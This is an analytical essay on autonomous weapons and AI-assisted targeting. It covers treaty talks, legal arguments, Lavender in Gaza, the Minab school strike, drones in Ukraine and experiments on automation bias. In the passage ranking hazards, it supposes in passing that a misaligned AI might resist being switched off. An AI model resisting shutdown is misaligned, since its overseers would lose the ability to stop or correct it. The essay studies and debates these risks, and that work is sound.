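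Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that states will start to treat AI research as a military secret, restricting publications and barring foreign scientists. They point to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then founded China's rocket programme. They also doubt that controls on computer chips would stop autonomous weapons from spreading. The V-Bat, an American drone that can operate in swarms, uses a processor capable of 100 trillion operations per second, well below the 4,800 trillion at which American export limits started when they wrote.

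### A treaty as practice

Aguirre argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be valuable even to someone who cared only about advanced AI, because it would be practice for a harder agreement on that. With both technologies, rivals are tempted to race, governments keep secrets, and the systems may behave unpredictably. Both are dangerous while they are unreliable, and remain so once they work well. Many institutions that govern AI leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they gain no experience with the hardest part of the problem. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, since most AI researchers opposed an arms race and few interest groups were pushing for one.

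The commenter doubted most of this, saying that the 1997 landmine convention hadn't obviously taught anyone how to coordinate on advanced AI and that civilian technology seemed an easier place to begin. Aguirre answered that agreements on easier subjects would teach less, because the point was to show that states could agree on something important to their armed forces. He preferred the treaty banning biological weapons as a model. Russell uses the same precedent. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons could become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he had become convinced that they would make the United States less secure.

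The Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. Governments could conclude that agreements restrain only honest countries. The commenter raised a similar concern that campaigns turning the public against autonomous weapons mainly in English-speaking democracies might restrain one side before any treaty existed. Aguirre thought a willingness to give up the weapons was a necessary first step towards an agreement.

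A failed attempt at a treaty could be worse than no attempt. If the great powers block one for years and face no consequences, they learn that they can do the same with advanced AI. If other states sign without them, the lesson may be that restraint is only for countries that were never going to win the race. The commenter also predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and the war in Ukraine has made them much more useful. The November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, so the pessimists now have the stronger case about the Geneva talks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who share the worry, had already turned to transparency and limits on how states use the weapons in 2024, when they thought the time for discussing a full ban was increasingly in the past.

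But an agreement on advanced AI could succeed even if one on autonomous weapons failed. A drone can run on a small, widely available chip, and inspectors can't tell from the outside whether the drone waits for a person's approval before attacking. Training the most capable AI systems takes huge data centres, which use as much power as a city and are hard to hide. Compliance may therefore be harder to verify for weapons, which Aguirre treats as the practice case, than for advanced AI.

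## The case that the hazard is overrated or wrongly described

Not everyone regrets that the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. Some roboticists and military lawyers think a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. Other critics think campaigners worry about the wrong machines, because software that proposes targets to people has already contributed to civilian deaths. Some researchers of global catastrophe dislike the weapons but doubt they could threaten humanity as a whole.

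### Machines without fear or revenge

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how badly people behave in war. He lists reasons why soldiers commit atrocities, such as revenge for dead friends, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property when there was no need.

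A robot has none of these motives. It doesn't have to protect itself, so its owner can program it to hold fire until it has confirmed the target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It can carry radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. In a mixed unit it could also record what the human soldiers do, which might make them behave better. Arkin concludes that if robots can eventually follow the law of war more closely than soldiers do, they will save civilian lives, and there may be a moral duty to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch had itself made a similar argument for precision-guided bombs in cities.

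The best single case for Arkin's view that machines could be safer than people is the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. Michael Schmitt, then head of international law at the US Naval War College, describes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. Arkin attributes such errors to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. But in the Patriot accident that destroyed a Tornado jet in 2003, the software was wrong and the crew trusted it. So a few famous accidents can't settle whether people or machines are safer.

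Arkin's claim is fairly modest. He expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, highly specific situations while working alongside human troops, and he expected this to happen "not soon and not easily". His own evidence was a prototype tested in simulation. He called a ban premature but supported the moratorium that Heyns proposed in 2013.

One answer to him is that most of these advantages don't require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot also has no life to lose, and it can carry the same sensors. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a US statement to the Geneva expert group, lists five ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians: munitions that disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need to fire at once in self-defence. Only automated selection and engagement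 clearly needs an autonomous weapon, so a treaty could ban such weapons and still allow most of the list.

Another answer is that weapons that remove a soldier's fear may also remove his restraint. Sharkey (2012), a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban, observes that weapons used from a distance overcome both a soldier's fear of being killed and his resistance to killing. But Schmitt is unpersuaded by appeals to human compassion, and cites Rwanda and the Balkans as places where emotion led to slaughter.

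The more serious problem is that Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same situation, but the total harm also depends on how many attacks an army launches. The Future of Life Institute (2024), in a guide for diplomats, responds to the claim that autonomous weapons will mean fewer civilian deaths by pointing to the speed and scale at which armies can deploy them. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 2% of attacks and autonomous weapons do so in 1%. If the weapons are so cheap that the army launches three times as many attacks, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises by half.

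In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin's threshold for accepting autonomous weapons is that they outperform soldiers on civilian casualties. A fair test would compare the two on similar missions, including some where people try to surrender, and would count attacks as well as errors. Poor results should change the mind of Arkin, who says he is not averse to a ban. Good results should persuade anyone whose main objection is that machines make mistakes, but no result would persuade someone who objects on grounds of dignity.

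### Is existing law enough?

Schmitt wrote his article in reply to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which he thought confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy troops. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian could still be used lawfully against tanks in a remote desert. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the duty of distinction.

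On proportionality, Schmitt suggests that a commander could set the maximum acceptable civilian harm for each type of target in advance. The limit would have to be very conservative, but the software could raise it in specified circumstances, such as when it detects several tanks together. He concedes that machines are unlikely to make robust judgements of military advantage in the near future.

His best argument rests on the duty to take precautions, which he says *Losing Humanity* inexplicably leaves out. Attackers must choose the feasible means that would achieve the same result with the least civilian harm. Suppose a commander has to destroy a rocket launcher, and expects artillery to kill six civilians and an autonomous drone to kill two. Existing law requires the drone, and would forbid it if the numbers were reversed. A ban would rule out the drone in both cases, so in the first case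 the commander could lawfully use the artillery, provided that six deaths were not excessive.

This works only if the commander's estimates are sound, and it is hard to estimate a strike's harm without knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit. Legal reviews don't solve this problem because, as Schmitt explains, reviewers ask in the abstract whether a weapon's intended use would be lawful, and generally leave proportionality and precautions to whoever uses it. A weapon can therefore pass review before anyone has made the judgement that worries critics most.

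The Geneva experts' draft shows how little the two sides disagree about what the law says. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for stronger ones. A government that opposes a treaty could cite the same repetition as proof that one is unnecessary. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that reported from the talks, the ICRC's answer is that the text should also clarify how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures.

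The United States has argued since at least 2018, when it submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* to the expert group, that such technology can protect civilians. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the latest US working paper, dated 4 November 2026. In it, the United States says that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that states' practice shows autonomy can reduce risks to civilians when used appropriately. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, which states could adopt and update faster than a treaty.

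Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians. The practice argument holds for those uses, but they are weak evidence of how a drone would perform when looking for fighters in a town. As for the proposed delay, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, had already warned in March that waiting could leave governments overtaken by the technology, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

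American diplomats also object to any fixed standard of control. At the March session they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. They hold that the right amount of human input varies, so a system defending against drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city. Mako and Al-Thani accept that this flexibility may work in short engagements, but think reports from Gaza cast serious doubt on it in long campaigns with thousands of targets.

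Publishing governments' legal reviews of autonomous weapons would partly test whether existing law is enough. A treaty would add little if reviewers in Washington, Berlin and Ankara independently reached the same limits. But if two states cited the same articles and one approved a weapon that the other considered plainly illegal, that would be strong evidence for new rules.

### Why a ban might fail

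Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, accept that autonomous weapons carry real dangers but think a ban is the wrong response. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they imagine a small armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. The next version fires unless the soldier vetoes the shot. A later version needs permission only when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a certain level. Because each change is small, they expected that states would never agree on which version to prohibit.

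They also expected the states most likely to misuse the weapons to ignore a ban. An autonomous weapon that breaks the law is easier to build than one that obeys it, so a ban might stop careful governments from developing the better versions while everyone else built crude ones. If the ban also covered research, nobody would find out what benefits they had given up. They rejected the worry that safer wars would be more frequent, arguing that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to make leaders think twice treats those people as hostages.

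Their forecast about definitions looks too pessimistic now that 128 countries have backed a definition, although agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is doesn't settle which ones to ban. Their forecast about the great powers has been much more accurate. Experience with landmines also supports them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Supporters of that convention can reply that most of its members have stayed, and that a ban needn't be universal to reduce the number of weapons in use.

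As an alternative, Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to develop strict internal standards, explain them publicly and share test results with allies, so that its example would lead to common norms. This depends on Washington keeping its standards. If Human Rights Watch is right that a January 2026 memo dropped the Pentagon's requirement for human judgement, the example has become much less useful.

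### Fighting through jamming

An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and Anderson and Waxman noted that one solution is to sever the link and let the weapon run on its own programming. This has become an urgent practical question in the war in Ukraine, where many attack drones send video to a pilot by radio and a jammer near the target can cut the signal in the last few hundred metres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

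A country in Ukraine's position has a strong argument against a ban on autonomous weapons. It is defending itself against a larger army and doesn't have enough soldiers to do without drones. Its enemy jams those drones and opposes a treaty. A ban that only the defender obeyed would help the aggressor, and those harmed would include the civilians whom humanitarian law is supposed to protect.

How far this justifies autonomous weapons depends on what the drone does after it loses the signal. If the pilot has already picked out a tank and the drone only follows it for the last stretch, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and a treaty on such weapons wouldn't affect it. Pilots can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

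The hard case is a drone that loses contact before anyone has seen a target. The ICRC's proposed rules would let it attack a tank but not infantry. They would also require a person to supervise it and be able to switch it off, and jamming prevents both. The experts' 2025 draft is more permissive, because its "and/or" seems to allow a self-destruct mechanism instead of an operator's off switch. Military need and the humanitarian position therefore do conflict, but over far fewer drones than the phrase "jamming makes autonomy necessary" suggests.

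Military need doesn't excuse illegal attacks. Schmitt treats necessity as a principle underlying all of humanitarian law, so states have already taken it into account in the rules. The useful evidence would be the share of missions that fail with a drone locked onto a target or controlled by wire but would succeed with one that finds targets by itself. If that share is small, Ukraine would lose little by accepting limits, but if it is large, supporters of a ban have to explain why a country under invasion should accept the losses.

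### Misplaced attention

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that policy on AI and weapons has concentrated on the possibility that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They think this has drawn attention away from what armed forces do with AI now, which is mostly surveillance, intelligence and finding targets. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

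Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza. They say the systems relied on fallible collection and use of personal information and facilitated a large civilian death toll. None of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI behind ChatGPT, but the researchers see them as a precedent because companies have begun to offer foundation models for similar work. They mention a contractor whose software automatically generates targeting reports from public sources, which are notoriously inaccurate.

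Their argument about regulation depends on the personal data used to train foundation models. Companies collect enormous amounts of it, scraping some from the internet and buying some from data brokers. The same details that help an advertiser find customers can help an army find people. Researchers have shown that outsiders can extract training data from a model by studying its answers, so an enemy could get this information without stealing the model.

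The rules governments were considering in 2024 did little about any of this. An American executive order of the time required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold almost no existing model had reached. An army could build a targeting system with far less computing. Khlaaf and colleagues would remove personal data from the training of commercial models, and think it may be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from those models.

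Khlaaf and Myers West took the criticism further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argued that AI companies and some AI safety organisations had invoked an arms race and speculative existential risks, and had thereby helped to replace the strict safety standards of nuclear and defence engineering with weaker ones. On this view, talk of catastrophe distracts people and also makes it easier to sell unreliable systems to armed forces.

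Khlaaf and colleagues were criticising a preoccupation with weapons of mass destruction, but their reasoning also applies to the debate over autonomous weapons. A decade of talks on weapons that choose their own targets gave much less time to software that recommends targets to people. Anderson (2017), whose politics are very different, raised a similar question about priorities. He asked why states were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons, which he called hypothetical, when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. The war in Ukraine has since made autonomous weapons much less hypothetical, which largely explains the hurry to regulate them.

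Khlaaf and colleagues criticise the focus on hypothetical risks, but they do not think the hazard of military AI is overrated. They describe surveillance and targeting as the uses that pose "life-or-death stakes" for civilians today, and they also warn of escalation. They would agree with Human Rights Watch that the hazard is grave, but disagree about which machines create it.

Campaigners can answer that they oppose both autonomous weapons and decision-support software. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza. This answer is awkward because the paper uses those reports to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which might not cover the systems involved if a person approved each target. A better reply is that diplomats need something they can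 define. They have taken more than ten years to define an autonomous weapon, and decision-support software would probably be harder because it ranges from maps to lists of people to kill.

The narrow focus on autonomous weapons will have been a reasonable first step if governments that accept limits on these weapons go on to regulate targeting software. If those governments instead defend the software on the grounds that a human approves each strike, Khlaaf and colleagues will have been right that the focus does harm.

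### Ranking the weapons below pandemics and misaligned AI

Some catastrophic-risk researchers would reverse Khlaaf's priorities and rank engineered pathogens far above anything now on a battlefield. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. He gave one in ten for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people don't share), one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. He gave no separate estimate for autonomous weapons. Ord presented these figures as rough judgements, not model outputs.

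Someone could reasonably rank autonomous weapons below viruses and misaligned AI. A virus copies itself inside its victims, so a small release can spread around the world, but someone has to build every drone and bring it within range. A drone also stops when its battery runs out, while a misaligned AI might resist being switched off. Maas and colleagues judged swarms not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, let alone extinction.

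In *On AI Weapons*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing the most good with limited resources, Kyle Bogosian concluded that autonomous weapons were somewhat more likely to be good than bad, and that opposing them wasn't worth the effort. But he thought one danger deserved more attention, which was who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

Human rights advocates can reject extinction as the test for ranking hazards. They never claimed that the weapons would end humanity, and a massacre of 50,000 people is a top-ranked hazard by any ordinary standard. This is a fair reply to the public, but it won't persuade a donor who has to choose between funding a campaign against killer robots and a vaccine laboratory.

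Aguirre, himself a catastrophic-risk researcher, replied that the weapons matter indirectly, through war between great powers and through what states learn about governing AI. Ord's framework allows for this, since he treats great-power war as a "risk factor" that makes other catastrophes more likely. On his estimates, the effect on AI risk would matter more. If autonomous weapons made a nuclear catastrophe 50% more likely, they would add one in 2,000 to the total risk, which is less than a sixtieth of his figure for engineered pandemics. If a military race made states slightly more careless with advanced AI, and raised the risk from AI by only a twentieth, it would add one in 200, ten times as much as the nuclear effect.

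So a reader who accepts Ord's estimates should care less about swarms than about whether military competition changes how carefully governments and companies build their most powerful systems. There is still little evidence on that question. There would be good reason to rank autonomous weapons higher if an armed force skipped safety tests on one of those systems because a rival had fielded such weapons. The same would be true if a handful of people used drones to kill tens of thousands, because it would show that delivery and defence are smaller obstacles than the sceptics think. Cheap, reliable defences against swarms would be a reason to rank the weapons lower.

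## Whether human approval of targets protects civilians

Governments that resist new rules on military AI often say that a person still approves every strike. Critics reply that this approval can be a formality. The dispute is factual, and it matters most for decision-support systems, because human approval distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons.

Human approval protects civilians only when it stops an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead. Suppose software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the mistakes. Reviewers will then approve N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets. Most of the debate is about c, which seems to have been very low in some reported cases. But officers who choose targets without software also make mistakes, so a low c isn't enough to show whether the software leaves civilians worse off.

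### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known figures come from *'Lavender'* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024). Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that, in the first weeks of the war in Gaza in 2023, the army relied almost completely on a system called Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the article, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. A related system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

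The officers also said Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. Ynetnews reports that the army got this figure by checking a random sample, then approved extensive use of the system.

"90% accurate" almost certainly means that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant, or about 3,700 of 37,000. If it meant that Lavender had misjudged a tenth of everyone it scored, the system would have marked about 200,000 civilians in a population of some two million, far more than the 37,000 people on its list. The estimate of 3,700 also has a margin of error. If the army checked 300 names, for example, the number would be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

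This is a count of people marked as targets. The number killed because of mistaken markings could be much lower, since the army may not have attacked everyone on the list. It could also be higher, because a bomb that hits a target's house can kill other people inside.

One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man, according to a passage Longreads (2024) excerpted. That check could catch only cases where Lavender had marked a woman. A male civil defence worker whose contacts resembled a fighter's would pass. If 200 of the 3,700 wrong names were women's, c, the share of errors caught, would be about 5%, and 3,500 wrong names would remain.

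The table shows why an army in a hurry might accept so little review. It uses an invented staffing level of 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day.

| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Time for 20 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 day |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 31 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 185 days |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. In November 2023, however, it had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools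 to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Rules can require independent verification even if officers only glance at a name in practice. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. Physical evidence can't resolve this, because a crater doesn't show how the target got onto a list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The most useful record would be a log of how long each reviewer had each file open and how many names they rejected.

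Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, giving human reviewers more time would have been of limited help, because a reviewer who sees the same faulty data as the software will tend to make the same mistake.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

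Satellite images give good evidence of what the attackers could have known about the school, which stood beside, or perhaps within, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of the images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

Satellite images can't show what part AI played, and the anonymous sources disagree about it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They thought the compound was probably on a target list that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had built up over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again one or two days before the strike, but without comparing new images to old ones,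 they had little reason to doubt that it was a military site. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have turned up the school.

A Bloomberg investigation in September was less kind to the software. It drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it. The headline overstates the findings, which list AI as one cause among several:

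- An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- Some staff expected Maven, the targeting platform built by the company Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't.

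CNN's sources gave a different account of the last point, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". So either staff relied on a check that didn't exist, which would be a fairly clear case of trusting a machine too much, or they overrode the machine's alerts, which is almost the opposite.

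It is also unclear where the target came from. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. This could be compatible with Albergotti's account if Maven took the site from the old list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. If he is right, human approval failed at Minab regardless of what the software did. Spending longer on the same file probably wouldn't have helped the reviewers much, since they needed the 2019 note or a recent photograph.

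The official account gives few details. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted to causing civilian harm, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard base. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. It later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

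Computers are good at finding stale data, so using more software to address the problem is reasonable. It could still backfire if staff respond by checking less themselves.

The pace of the war has drawn as much criticism as the software. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can verify targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people work at once and planners can prepare targets months ahead. Calculating the time spent on each review would require knowing how many reviewers there were and when they did the work.

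The war also provides hardly any strikes without the software to compare with those that used it. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus.

### Drones over Ukraine

Reviewers in Gaza and Iran approved targets from a file, whereas in Ukraine the person who approves a target is often a pilot watching live video. The question in Ukraine is what happens after the pilot chooses a target.

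Many drones on both sides can now follow a target through the last stretch of an attack, when jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% of attempts to around 70–80%. The higher hit rate is evidence of military value but only weak evidence about harm to civilians. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 400 metres in 16 seconds, so the pilot's approval is only slightly out of date when the drone hits. But a pilot who has lost the link can't withdraw that approval if a child runs into the road.

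In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, and described the small AI computer on board. The claim comes from one side in the war, but it rests partly on captured hardware, which makes it better evidence than a press statement alone. The hardware shows what the drone might be able to do, but not whether software or a pilot chose the target in any particular attack.

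A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the available targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to today's software. They also don't separate missed targets, which do civilians no harm, from errors that might, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank.

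The war has also produced the clearest evidence that human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it is trying to protect them. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones in Kherson province. The pilots could see the people they were attacking, and the attacks were not mistakes that a reviewer could have caught.

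### What experiments show

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Reporters in a war zone usually can't measure this, but experimenters can because they know the right answer. The largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

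Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised five times, with feedback after each answer, and then identified ten more aircraft. This time they had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from an adviser and could change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was correct.

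Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23% of the time. This figure understates the advisers' influence, because their suggestions were right in about half the rounds and so must have contradicted the participant about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

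Experience with AI mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people would switch their answers on an AI's advice. The rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and appropriate reliance among people who know a lot.

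The first two parts of that interpretation are plausible, but the third doesn't follow from the switching rate. If a 20% rate indicates that novices are too suspicious of AI, a 16% rate could indicate that experts are even more suspicious. The analysis doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, so settling this would require knowing how often each group switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

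The switching may also not all be bias, because the task was hard. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The experiment shows that advice changes people's decisions under time pressure and that training might affect how much, but it can't show how many civilians a reviewer would save.

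In a smaller pair of experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to strike. A robot then disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed their decision most of the time when it did, and their accuracy fell substantially. Comparing their accuracy before and after the advice shows how much harm the advice did.

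In both studies, the machine's advice was no better than chance, but armies presumably buy software that is usually right. Its errors are therefore rarer, and reviewers may get used to agreeing with it. Suppose an alert reviewer checks 1,000 proposed targets, of which 100 are wrong, and rejects every target that looks doubtful. If the reviewer's own judgement is right 84% of the time, the figure for the Pentagon's analysts, the reviewer stops 84 of the 100 wrong strikes but also rejects 144 of the 900 legitimate targets.

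This would be an excellent result for civilians, but a commander might see a reviewer whose objections are usually wrong. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews complained of constant pressure to provide more targets, and a reviewer under that pressure would soon learn to object less. The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both rely on the same ten-year-old photograph, the reviewer may stop none of the bad strikes.

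Volunteers in a laboratory feel none of that pressure. Officers have more training and more to lose from a mistake, which should make them more careful, but they are also tired and answer to superiors who want results. It isn't clear which difference matters more. Participants in these experiments had everything they needed on the screen, or had seen it there a moment earlier, so the results don't apply to a failure like Minab, where the crucial fact was in another database.

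### A comparison that falls short

The closest thing to a battlefield comparison comes from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examines American strikes before and after Maven's image recognition reached a base there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

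| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a change of that size could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a rise from one in seven to one in five would take nearly 700 strikes in each period.

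The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Looser rules could explain the whole increase. Counts of civilian deaths are also disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that the American command for Africa claimed to have killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017, while Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of them.

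The number of strikes Maven assisted is classified. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair response to claims that it did, but the same figures can't show that it increased harm.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person mistook it for a threat. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed. But a single case can't show how often the software instead reveals civilians whom a commander would otherwise have hit.

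### The test that would settle it

No public data compare civilian harm with and without targeting software under like conditions. Two studies could supply most of what is missing.

The first would measure c. Researchers would give serving officers target files from past wars, where investigators have since established who or what was there, and include a known share of wrong targets. One group of officers would work alone, a second would see the software's recommendation first, and a third would see it only after recording their own judgement. Within each group, some would have 20 seconds and others ten minutes. The researchers would count the wrong targets that officers approved and the legitimate ones they rejected. A few files should contain outdated information that an officer could correct only by asking for a new photograph.

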